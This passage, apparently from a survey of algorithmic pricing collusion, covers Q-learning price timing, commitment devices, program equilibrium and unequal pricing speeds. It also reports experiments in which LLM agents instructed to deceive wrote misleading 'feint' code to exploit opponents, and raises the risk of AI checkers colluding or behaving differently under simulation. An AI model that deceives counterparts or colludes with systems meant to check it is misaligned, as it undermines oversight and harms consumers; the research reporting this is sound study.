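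Banchio and Mantegazza prove that programs learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma instead of colluding if they can work out what their other actions would have earned and revise all their estimates after every round. This also explains the results of an earlier simulation by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, in which memoryless pricing programs charged high prices if they revised only the estimate for the price they had just used, and competitive prices if they revised all of them.

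Asker, Fershtman and Pakes call the first kind of program "asynchronous" and the second "synchronous", and other researchers have adopted these terms. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), for example, attributes collusion to the "asynchronous" nature of Q-learning. Here the terms describe which estimates a program revises, not whether two sellers change their prices at the same time. Confusing the two meanings leads to the wrong conclusion, because asynchronous price changes make high prices less likely, while asynchronous revision of estimates makes them more likely.

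### Updating at random times

Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) studied the timing of price changes directly in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*. Their two Q-learners operate in continuous time, and each updates its price at random moments. Whenever one updates, the other updates at the same moment with probability *q*. At *q* = 1 they always update together, and at *q* = 0 their updates are independent. Both update equally often on average, so the experiment excludes any effect of one seller being permanently faster than the other.

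In a real market, *q* could depend on how reliably a seller's software detects a rival's price change and responds immediately. It could also be the share of events, such as a surge in demand, that prompt both sellers to update. On an online marketplace, the platform might control *q*.

Conjeaud and colleagues compared three kinds of program in nearly the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. The first received no information about its rival's prices. The second received the rival's average price since its own last update, rounded to the nearest available price. The third received the rival's current price. The table shows the results at the two extremes of *q*.

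| What the program knows | Always updating together (*q* = 1) | Updating independently (*q* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its rival | High prices if exploration is rare | Roughly competitive prices |
| Rival's average price since its own last update | High prices, with punishment of price cuts | Index barely above that of random pricing, almost no punishment |
| Rival's current price | High prices, with punishment of price cuts | Index still very high, with punishment |

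When updates always coincide, the rival's average price over the interval equals its current price, because the rival has kept one price throughout. The two kinds of program differ only as *q* falls. Programs that saw the current price colluded at every value of *q*, while those that saw the average colluded only when *q* was high.

#### Why memoryless programs need to update together

The earlier example shows why independent updates break the cycle. Both programs are defecting, with estimates of 38 for cooperating and 39 for defecting. A updates first and switches to cooperating while B is still defecting. A earns 12, its estimate for cooperating drops to 0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × 12 = 35.4, and it returns to defecting at its next update. B earns 50 while A cooperates. If B has averaged 37.5 points since its last update, its estimate for defecting is 38.85, which is still above 38, so B keeps defecting.

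Conjeaud and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the timing midway through a run. Two memoryless programs, each choosing between a high and a low price, updated together 100,000 times and then independently. Before the change, they alternated between periods of high and low prices, and their estimates stayed high. Afterwards, the estimates fell and the programs mostly charged the low price. The programs and payoffs stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the timing caused the difference. The researchers show only one run in detail, but it agrees with their larger simulations, which averaged 100 runs for each combination of *q* and exploration rate.

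In those simulations, collusion initially fell as the exploration rate increased. At very high exploration rates, the collusion index rose again, but only because the programs often chose prices at random and most of the available prices were above the competitive level.

#### Why the current price matters

A program that sees only its rival's average price between updates cannot always tell that the rival has cut its price. Suppose the rival charges 1.90 for three quarters of the interval between two updates and 1.50 for the rest. The average is 1.80, the same as if the rival had charged 1.80 throughout. A program that sees the current price of 1.50 can respond at its next update, even if the two programs never update at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues don't test this explanation separately, but it fits the theory of repeated games, in which cooperation is harder to sustain if players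 notice fewer defections.

To detect punishment, the researchers forced one program to cut its price and recorded each program's next 30 updates. They compared the shapes of these price paths, allowing for differences in reaction speed, and tested whether a standard clustering method could separate them from the paths of untrained programs. The method mostly failed when the programs updated independently and saw only an average price. Because the test looks for a pattern that many trained programs share, it could miss punishments that take a different form in every run. The researchers did only ten runs for each value of *q*, but the index shows the same contrast between the two kinds of program.

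Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that concern about algorithmic collusion may be exaggerated in markets where sellers update independently and cannot easily see each other's current prices. In online retail, sellers often can see these prices easily. Calvano and colleagues note that sellers on Amazon can retrieve the current and past prices of any product with a simple query.

### Real collusion or too little exploration?

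The economists Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin have argued that high prices between Q-learners only look like collusion. As Conjeaud and colleagues summarise their argument, the programs have explored too little. A program that has rarely tried undercutting its rival may have a poor estimate of what undercutting earns and so keep its price high by mistake. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites later work by Abada and colleagues in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude.

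For programs without memory, this objection is largely right. They charge high prices because they misjudge the alternatives, and Banchio and Mantegazza's threshold shows how much exploration would correct the mistake. Banchio and Mantegazza still consider the result a form of collusion, because buyers pay more and an observer could not distinguish the outcome from that of a cartel whose members see each other's actions imperfectly. The correction could also be expensive, since it would require sellers to set two thirds of their prices at random, which few would want to do.

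The objection is weaker for programs with memory. Calvano and colleagues calculated the best response to each program's final strategy. In the version they studied closely, where random exploration alone tried each price in each situation about 20 times, both programs played a best response in about half of the sessions. Across all sessions, the programs earned on average only 0.2% less than the best attainable profit. If mistakes were keeping prices high, profits should have been lower where the programs played closer to equilibrium, but they were slightly higher. Profits also tended to be highest with extensive exploration and a low learning rate. Klein's 667 equilibrium runs also weaken the objection, because neither program could have gained by changing its strategy.

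It is less clear that the price cuts following a deviation are punishments. Epivent and Lambin found that Q-learners also cut their prices when a rival raises its price, even when they have settled on prices below the competitive level. A threat meant to keep prices high would not produce these cuts. Dorner adds that undercutting a rival who has just cut its price may be ordinary competition. Only a response that costs the punisher money in the short run is strong evidence of a collusive strategy.

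Calvano and colleagues' programs do not clearly pass Dorner's test. Under their demand formula, a seller interested only in the current round would answer a rival's price of 1.43 with about 1.46, and a price of 1.74 with about 1.59. The programs' typical response was 1.54, which is sometimes harsher and sometimes milder than short-term self-interest would suggest. Their behavior before anyone deviated is better evidence of collusion. When both charged 1.78, either could have earned more in that round by dropping to about 1.61, but neither did. Dorner accepts such restraint as a possible sign of collusion when costly punishment is absent.

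Other critics doubt that real firms would use these programs. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learners reach collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective, and points out that the simulations commit the competitors to the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when each firm chooses its own program's settings. They simulated a million pairs of settings for the learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor. Each pair played 40,000 rounds, and profits counted from the first round, so exploration had a cost.

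Only one pair of settings left neither firm able to gain by changing its own, and it led to prices only slightly above the competitive level. The firms had to choose their settings jointly to reach the most collusive pairs, which Carissimo and colleagues argue would be explicit collusion between the designers. Their result is specific to a small market with seven prices and programs that see only the rival's last price. It also assumes that each firm can find the best settings against its rival, which is hard without knowing what the rival is using. If both firms bought the same software and kept its default settings, they might end up with matching programs without agreeing to.

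### Timing rules for fuel prices

Petrol stations are a rough real-world comparison. Since 2001, Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme has required stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time, so that drivers can compare them. The Australian competition authority and academic economists have long disputed its effects, but according to Conjeaud and colleagues, the academic consensus points to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also made fuel prices more transparent but let stations change them at any time. Felix Montag and colleagues found that the German policy increased competition.

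The contrast is consistent with the finding that simultaneous updates help sellers collude, but it is only weak evidence. The two countries' fuel markets differ in many other ways. FuelWatch also began some 16 years before pricing algorithms became widely available to German stations, so Q-learning is unlikely to explain any effect it had on prices in its early years.

German petrol stations have also raised prices, although no rule makes them update their prices at the same time. Margins rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations after both adopted pricing software, while prices in areas with a single station did not change, according to a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues that Bichler and colleagues cite. Klein notes that the increase was gradual, as it would be if the programs were learning to coordinate. But Assad and colleagues inferred which stations used the software from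 changes in their pricing, and they did not know how the software worked.

In Conjeaud and colleagues' simulations, independent updates did not prevent collusion if each program had access to its rival's current price. They therefore suggest that regulators focus on what information sellers' software can access, for example by restricting the automated collection of rivals' prices. Platforms could give sellers only average prices over time. Limiting access would be difficult for fuel, because a rival's software can read the same published prices that help drivers find a cheaper station.

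## Binding commitments and agents that read each other's code

In a repeated game, a player cooperates because it would lose more later by defecting than it would gain now. Cooperation is also possible in a single round if the player can visibly give up the option of defecting. A commitment is a restriction on a player's own later actions that others can see and the player cannot undo at will. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that limiting one's own options can be an advantage. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of a player who hands its decision to an agent with an irreversible instruction. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on future AI systems, mentions the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering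 wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

A promise, such as B's promise to copy A's move, is weaker than a binding commitment because the player can still break it. A reputation gives a player a reason to keep its promises, but only while its future dealings are worth more than the gain from breaking one. A partner might predict from GPT-4o's record that it will cooperate, but the prediction doesn't prevent GPT-4o from defecting, and the partner can use it to exploit the model.

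### Unconditional and conditional commitments

A gains nothing by committing unconditionally. If A binds itself to cooperate, B defects and A gets 12. If A binds itself to defect, B defects too and A gets 25, the same as without a commitment.

Unconditional commitments can help in other games. The large seller that threatened a price war could keep the newcomer out if it made the war unavoidable. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) instead describes an agent that makes the others willing to cooperate by ruling out an action that threatens them.

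Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires a commitment that depends on what the other player does. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) quotes Schelling as writing in 1956 that a player "must commit himself to a conditional choice". If A moves first and B has committed to copying A's move, A cooperates and both get 40 points. Only B has to commit, and B gains 15 points by doing so.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct, probably because the player must bind itself to a more complex pattern of behaviour. They are also harder to define when both players choose at the same time, since one player can't copy a move the other hasn't made.

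### The commitment folk theorem

Suppose players A and B both commit to "I cooperate if and only if you do". Mutual cooperation satisfies both rules, but so does mutual defection. If A commits to match B's action and B commits to do the opposite of A's, no pair of actions satisfies both rules. Kalai and colleagues describe two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. Each price would have to be $50 below the other. Calculating the first shop's price requires the second shop's, which depends on the first shop's, and so on without end.

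In 1971, Nigel Howard avoided this regress with a hierarchy of rules. At the lowest level a player picks an action, and the rules at each higher level respond to rules from the level below. The system was complicated and had few applications.

Kalai and colleagues have a simpler solution, in which each player's commitment depends on the other's commitment rather than on the action it produces. In their example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma and can each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer always defects. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other lawyer is also flexible and otherwise defects. Each lawyer knows the other's type, so every combination leads to a single outcome. With the usual payoffs, one spouse earns the following.

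| | Other hires flexible lawyer | Other hires tough lawyer | Other has no lawyer, cooperates | Other has no lawyer, defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 40 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| **No lawyer, cooperates** | 12 | 12 | 40 | 12 |
| **No lawyer, defects** | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the other spouse also hires one. Both spouses then get 40, even though they play the game only once. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a spouse whose partner has hired a tough lawyer can't get more than 25.

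The commitment folk theorem generalises this example. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a set of commitment devices whose equilibria produce every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum. Players can decline to commit, and no device can depend on what an uncommitted player is about to do. The achievable payoffs are essentially those that the folk theorem for repeated games allows, but the players don't need to be patient or meet again.

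Players in a repeated game can achieve an average of several outcomes by alternating between them, but in a single round they need a lottery that neither can rig. In the proof, each device specifies a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices specify the same lottery, the part of their numbers' sum after the decimal point determines the outcome. If either player chooses its number uniformly at random, every value of that part is equally likely, whatever number the other player picks. If the devices specify different lotteries, both players use their fallback actions.

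For example, both players could name a lottery with a 50% chance that both cooperate and a 50% chance that A alone defects. A would average 45 points and B 26. This division required a δ of about 0.94 in the repeated game, but here it is an equilibrium in one round because a player who names anything else gets at most 25.

Like its repeated-game counterpart, the theorem doesn't determine which of the many possible outcomes will occur. Kalai and colleagues point out that players would struggle to choose matching commitments without communicating. So even players who can bind themselves may need to talk first. Kalai and colleagues also describe their commitment devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. Computer programs are a more concrete version of these devices.

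### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

#### Checking for an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Suppose A and B both submit it. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 40. If A submits anything else, B's program finds a difference and defects, leaving A with at most 25. The programs only compare texts, which avoids an infinite regress of each predicting the other.

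This arrangement is brittle. If B adds a comment that doesn't change what its program does, both programs defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds run by AI systems, each with some code specific to its own causes. Both systems could intend to cooperate and still fail the test because their code differs.

#### Looking for a proof

In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed FairBot, a program that bases its choice on what the other program does instead of how its text looks. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes FairBot as cooperating if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. No such proof exists for a program that always defects, because a sound system of logic can't prove a false statement. FairBot therefore defects, and both players get 25.

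When FairBot plays against itself, each copy seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this apparent circularity. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If P has a proof, each program finds it and cooperates, so P is true.
2. This follows from FairBot's code, so the logical system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
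3. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove this about P can also prove P itself.
4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate, and each player gets 40.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied a version called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which considers only proofs up to a fixed length. They showed that it still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

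Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it must be the one that defects. Neither program can prove what the other will do, so each takes its default action, which gives DupocBot a payoff of 50 and CupodBot 12.

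Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with the proof-checking language Lean, but they didn't run the programs' proof searches, which would take impractically long. Some match-ups remain undecided because the outcome depends on whether one program can prove, within its length limit, that another program's search will fail. Whether it can depends on an open problem about the length of proofs.

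#### Simulating the other program

A program could run the other program and copy the result, but if both do this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by adding some randomness. With a small probability ε, its program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response.

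Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 1%. A's program probably starts by simulating B's, which probably simulates A's in turn. Each program has a 1% chance of cooperating outright, so the chain ends after 100 programs on average. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so A cooperates. B cooperates for the same reason, and both players get 40.

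Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates 1% of the time. The defector averages 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 25 = 25.25 points, less than the 40 it could have had by cooperating. With these payoffs, defecting is no better than cooperating as long as ε is at most 0.6, so the program must simulate its opponent at least 40% of the time. The grim-trigger threshold for δ is also 0.4. The two match because each simulation stands in for an earlier round, as in Oesterheld's comparison of his program to tit-for-tat.

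The table shows how each program responds to four opponents.

| Opponent | Copy test | Proof search (high length limit) | Simulation (ε = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Copy with a comment added | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Program that always cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Program that always defects | defects | defects | defects 99% of the time |

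Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider simulation relatively robust because it treats any two programs alike if they behave identically. But it requires that a program can't tell a simulation from the real game, because otherwise the program could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

### Language models as authors and readers of programs

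Analysing an unfamiliar program is difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Language models may be better at analysing programs, since they can judge code without a formal proof.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could read such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. They checked the answers by running the programs. To stop the models from relying on familiar names such as "tit for tat", they also hid the strategies' names in one version and scrambled every name in the code in another.

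| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The better models clearly used the logic of the code and not just the names. Whether their reading is accurate enough depends on the payoffs. If B's program answers defection with defection, A needs the same 46% confidence that the first mover needs in a single round, so a reader that is right 85% of the time could be quite useful. But nobody wrote the library's programs to mislead a reader, and the test used a single, very simple partner. It also didn't include the circular case in which two programs each depend on the other.

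Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs and play against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent described a strategy in words, turned it into a Python program and submitted it for a ten-round game. The program received the opponent's code as an input. Before writing its next program, the agent could read its opponent's previous one and see the results. The two games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and lose two points when the other player takes a coin of their colour.

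Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. GPT-4o then classified each program's strategy. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program, sometimes copied its logic and rarely tried to exploit it. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they made much use of feints, meaning code that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game wrote a program that simulated a greedy reply to each of its possible moves and chose the move with the best resulting score.

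Deception didn't earn especially high scores. Every type of agent scored best against cooperative opponents, but the deceptive and purely payoff-maximising agents exploited them only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, the payoff maximisers took over.

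These results are weak evidence for program equilibrium. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and more like tit-for-tat, which uses only the history of play. Since each program played ten rounds, ordinary reciprocity could explain the cooperation. A single-round game would be a better test, because a program could base its move only on the other's code.

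In Glass, each player's strategy is a short text instead of a program. A language model reads both texts and decides whether one player splits a sum of money equally with the other or keeps it all. The players then swap roles. Of nine strategies, the seven that took account of the other player's text finished ahead of "always share", and "always take" came last. The winning strategy shared with any strategy that would share with it.

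When that strategy meets a copy of itself, the text is consistent with both agents sharing and with both taking, as it was for two commitments to match. Cooperation therefore depended on which outcome the judging model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose, and it chose sharing. Two other models each agreed with at least 78 of its 81 decisions across the tournament. Glass notes that using a model removes the brittleness of exact comparisons but introduces misreadings. Real opponents might also each use their own reader, and the two could disagree.

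### Is the code shown the code that runs?

Reading a program is useless if its owner can run a different one. Suppose A's program cooperates after inspecting B's, and B then substitutes a program that looks the same to A but defects, which gives B 50 instead of 40. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always make such a substitution, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma.

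They also examined partial transparency, using eight simple programs that received only a noisy signal of which program they faced. A program cooperated if it was sufficiently confident that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the required confidence was 80%, full cooperation became an equilibrium once the signal removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent. When the required confidence was 50%, removing 14% was enough. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These signals reflected how similarly programs behaved, and signals based on similar code gave the same general pattern.

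The exact figures depend on the programs and payoffs chosen, and none of the programs resembles a large language model. Duclaux and colleagues also suggest that the sharp thresholds could be used to prevent collusion. Designers of AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work may want to limit what the systems can learn about one another.

Special hardware can be used to prove which program is running. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, which isolate a program from the rest of the computer so that even the machine's owner can't tamper with it. An outsider can check cryptographically that a particular program is running inside, a process called remote attestation. The paper cites a slowdown of at most 7% on recent NVIDIA chips, so running language models this way is practical. The protection isn't perfect, since researchers have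 broken into such environments by exploiting details like the timing of memory access.

Attestation can show which language model an agent is running but not what the model will do, because its behaviour depends on billions of parameters that no partner can read as a strategy. The agent could instead write a short program and commit to running it, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, though a short program may be too simple for many real negotiations.

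*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* proposes two other remedies for agents too complex to inspect. Several agents could jointly build a much more capable system to judge whether each intends to keep its commitments, although this might take more resources than the extra cooperation is worth. They could also rely on chains of trust: if A can verify B because they share components, and B can verify C because of their history, A and C can make agreements through B. Either remedy brings in a third party, much like a contract or a mediator.

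### Private information

The examples so far assume that both players know the payoffs. Suppose instead that B earns either 25 or 42 points from mutual defection, and only B knows which. If B earns 42, it will refuse mutual cooperation at 40 points each. It would accept a lottery that gives it 45 on average and A 26, and both would gain. But if B earns 25, it can claim to earn 42 to get the same terms. If A protects itself by insisting on 40 each, it loses the agreement when B really does earn 42.

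Conditional commitments alone can't remove this problem. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that when players already have private information, such commitments support only outcomes in which no player would gain by pretending to have different information.

Transparent programs might do better by disclosing the information itself. B may hesitate to prove that its figure is 42, since A could then offer it barely more than that. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton introduce commitments that reveal private information only under certain conditions. B's program could, for instance, disclose the figure only to a program that will not use it to bargain harder. They prove a folk theorem that gives conditions under which the players can reach an efficient outcome without a mediator. The approach requires that B can prove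 the information it discloses.

Trusted hardware could also let agents share secrets while they negotiate. Schlegel and Sun propose doing this in an environment that deletes the secrets if the agents don't reach an agreement. A seller of information could then let a buyer's agent inspect it without the buyer keeping it if there is no sale.

A commitment can also carry information by itself. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure lies in one of three places, and two people must meet there to dig it up. Each knows only whether it is at their own home. Without communication, they can succeed at most two thirds of the time. Suppose each can commit either to stay at home or to be flexible, going to the other's home if the other stays and to the third place if both are flexible. If each commits to stay when the treasure is at their own home and to be flexible otherwise, they always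 meet at the treasure.

### Races to commit first

An agent that commits early can try to dictate the terms. Suppose A's program cooperates only with programs that accept the lottery giving A 45 points and B 26, and defects against all others. If B sees this before choosing its own program, its best response is to accept, since 26 points is better than the 25 it would get by refusing. A gains 5 points over equal cooperation by moving first. B has the same incentive, so each may try to commit before the other.

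If both demand 45 points before seeing the other's program, their demands are incompatible and both programs defect. The table shows A's and B's average payoffs when each can either make this demand or accept whatever the other proposes. If neither demands more, they cooperate equally.

| | B accepts | B demands 45 |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 40, 40 | 26, 45 |
| **A demands 45** | 45, 26 | 25, 25 |

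The power to commit has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. Each player wants to demand more if the other will give in, and to give in if the other won't. If they choose simultaneously and neither has a special role, the equilibrium is for each to demand more with probability 5/6. Both then demand more about 69% of the time, and they average 28.3 points each, only slightly more than if they couldn't commit at all.

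Racing also encourages agents to commit before they know much about each other. A program written early may not recognise a later program that would have cooperated, or may demand terms that the other side can't accept.

One possible defence is a commitment to equal terms. If B's program cooperates only on a 40–40 split and defects against anyone who demands more, A gets 40 by accepting the equal split and 25 by demanding 45. But A must be able to see B's commitment before making its own. The players must also agree on what is fair, which is easy with a symmetric payoff table and much harder when their costs and opportunities differ. Two programs committed to different ideas of fairness can clash as badly as two greedy ones.

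Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a more gradual approach based on disarmament. Players take turns giving up some of their options and verify each step before taking the next, so neither has to make one large commitment before the other has done anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, A could first rule out defecting with probability above 95%, and B could then do the same. If B stopped there, A would have lost at most 0.65 points.

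The steps must be ordered so that no player has a reason to stop early, and some games have no such order. Working out whether one exists can be computationally very hard. But players can always achieve cooperation if they can give up particular probabilities of taking an action, as well as whole actions. Conitzer and Oesterheld think this is more natural for AI agents than for people, because two agents could take turns committing lines of code that rule those probabilities out.

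## A pricing algorithm as a commitment

A seller usually leaves a pricing rule, such as "charge 2% less than the cheapest rival", in place for days or weeks, while its software applies the rule every hour or every few minutes. Until the seller revises it, prices follow the rule even when a manager reviewing the market would choose differently. The rule is therefore a short-lived commitment, provided that rivals can work it out from the prices they see.

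Speed has a similar effect. If one seller can change its price every hour and another only on Sundays, the fast seller can respond to the slow one's price within an hour, while the slow seller can't answer until the following Sunday. In effect, the slow seller moves first.

### A slow seller and a fast one

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus half the rival's price. If the rival charges *p*, a seller earns most by charging 0.5 + *p*/4.

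| | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speeds, simultaneous pricing | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| One seller much faster | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| Prices that maximise joint profit | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With equal speeds, each seller takes the other's price as given, and both charge 0.667. A slow seller knows that its faster rival will reply with 0.5 plus a quarter of whatever it charges. Its sales are then 1.25 − 0.875 × its own price, and its profit is highest at a price of 0.714, to which the fast seller replies with 0.679. The slow seller would earn slightly more by cutting its price to 0.670 if the fast seller stayed at 0.679, but the fast seller would cut its price too.

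Both sellers gain a little, and this outcome scores about 0.16 on the collusion index. If the fast seller can react only halfway through the slow seller's week, the prices are 0.690 and 0.672.

When two sellers set prices in turn, the first has a reason to charge more than it would if they set prices simultaneously, because the second seller's best price rises with the first's. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, moving in turn doesn't change the outcome, because the second player defects whatever the first has done.

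The slow seller has no reason to buy equally fast software, because both prices would then return to 0.667 and its profit would fall from 0.446 to 0.444.

### Unequal speeds in online retail

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) developed the general version of this model to explain what they had seen in online shops. They collected hourly prices of allergy drugs from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019, and anonymized the retailers as A to E.

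| Retailer | When it changes prices | Price of identical products compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Any hour | – |
| B | Any hour | +7% |
| C | Once a day, early in the morning | +10% |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | +28% |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | +33% |

The fast retailers seemed to react to the slow ones. In the three days after D changed a product's price, A made about 13% more changes than usual to its own price for that product, and B made about 34% more.

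Brown and MacKay estimated the effect on prices by fitting a model of demand to the retailers' average prices and approximate market shares, then calculating what the five would charge if they all set prices simultaneously. By this estimate, the unequal speeds raised average prices by 5.2% and profits by 9.6%, and reduced consumers' gains from buying by 4.1%.

The large price gaps in the table are weaker evidence for the effect of speed than they look. In the fitted model, E would charge about 36% more than A even if all five retailers priced simultaneously, compared with 32% at their actual speeds. Differences in demand explain the gap between A and E, while speed matters more for the gap between A and B. The model also assumes that faster retailers respond before slower ones have sold much, but A and B took two or three days to react to prices that lasted a week. The effect could plausibly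 be as large as 5.2%, but that figure is not a direct measurement.

### When both sellers install rules

Now suppose that both sellers have fast software and commit to a rule until the next revision. If each installed its best reply, 0.5 plus a quarter of the rival's price, both prices would settle at 0.667. But these rules are not an equilibrium, because a seller whose rival uses that rule earns more by fixing its own price at 0.714.

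Other rules support higher prices. If each seller charges 0.4 plus half the rival's price, both settle at 0.8 and earn 0.48. Neither can gain by installing a different rule, because the rival's software matches half of any price cut and the cut therefore attracts fewer customers. A regulator without detailed knowledge of demand could hardly tell this rule from the competitive one.

Brown and MacKay prove that simple rules of this kind can support almost any pair of prices, including low ones, so their model has many equilibria, as in the folk theorem. When they simulated sellers that experimented with such rules, prices mostly ended up above the competitive level.

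In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) let sellers revise their rules at random times and reach the stronger conclusion that, with two possible prices and standard demand, the high price is the only lasting outcome. Suppose, with the payoffs in the table, that A's software always charges the low price. B loses nothing by installing tit-for-tat, since it too will charge the low price against A and earn 25. When A next revises its rule, its best choice is also tit-for-tat, starting from the high price, and both then earn 40. Permanent defection is therefore not an equilibrium of this game, although it is one in the ordinary repeated game at any δ.

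This result requires software that reacts quickly enough for a seller to discover its rival's rule by trying a few prices. It also assumes that sellers respond only to the rules and prices currently in force. If they can respond to the whole history, equilibria with lasting conflict are possible again.

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows that a single seller can do even better by combining speed with a lasting rule. In the example with demand of 1 − own price + half the rival's price, the fast seller could install a rule that charges 0.965 as long as the slow seller charges 1.062, and otherwise switches instantly to the best reply. The slow seller's best alternative price is 0.714, which earns it 0.446, the same as complying. The fast seller earns 0.546, more than an equal share of the maximum joint profit, and buyers pay slightly more on average than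 they would to a cartel.

The fast seller needs the commitment because it would earn more by cutting its own price to 0.766 once its rival charges 1.062. The rival doesn't need to care about the future or agree to anything. In Brown and MacKay's simulations, even a rival that sets prices with a learning rule soon reaches this outcome.

### High prices without threats

That rule contains an explicit threat, which a regulator could in principle find and ban. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, ask whether banning threats would be enough to restore competitive prices. Their model has two sellers. The "learner" runs a program with a no-regret guarantee, and the "optimiser" looks for a profitable way to price against it.

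Regret compares what a program earned with what the best single price would have earned against the same sequence of rival prices. If a program earned 300 over 1,000 rounds and the best fixed price would have earned 310, its regret is 10, or 0.01 a round. A program has no regret if, whatever the rival does,

total profit over *T* rounds ≥ profit from the best fixed price − *r*(*T*),

where *r*(*T*)/*T* shrinks to zero as *T* grows. The comparison holds the rival's prices fixed, so it ignores how the rival might have reacted to a different price.

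In the simplest version of the model, the sellers have no costs and offer identical products. Buyers purchase a fixed quantity at any price up to 1, always from the cheaper seller. The monopoly price is 1, and competition should push the price almost to zero.

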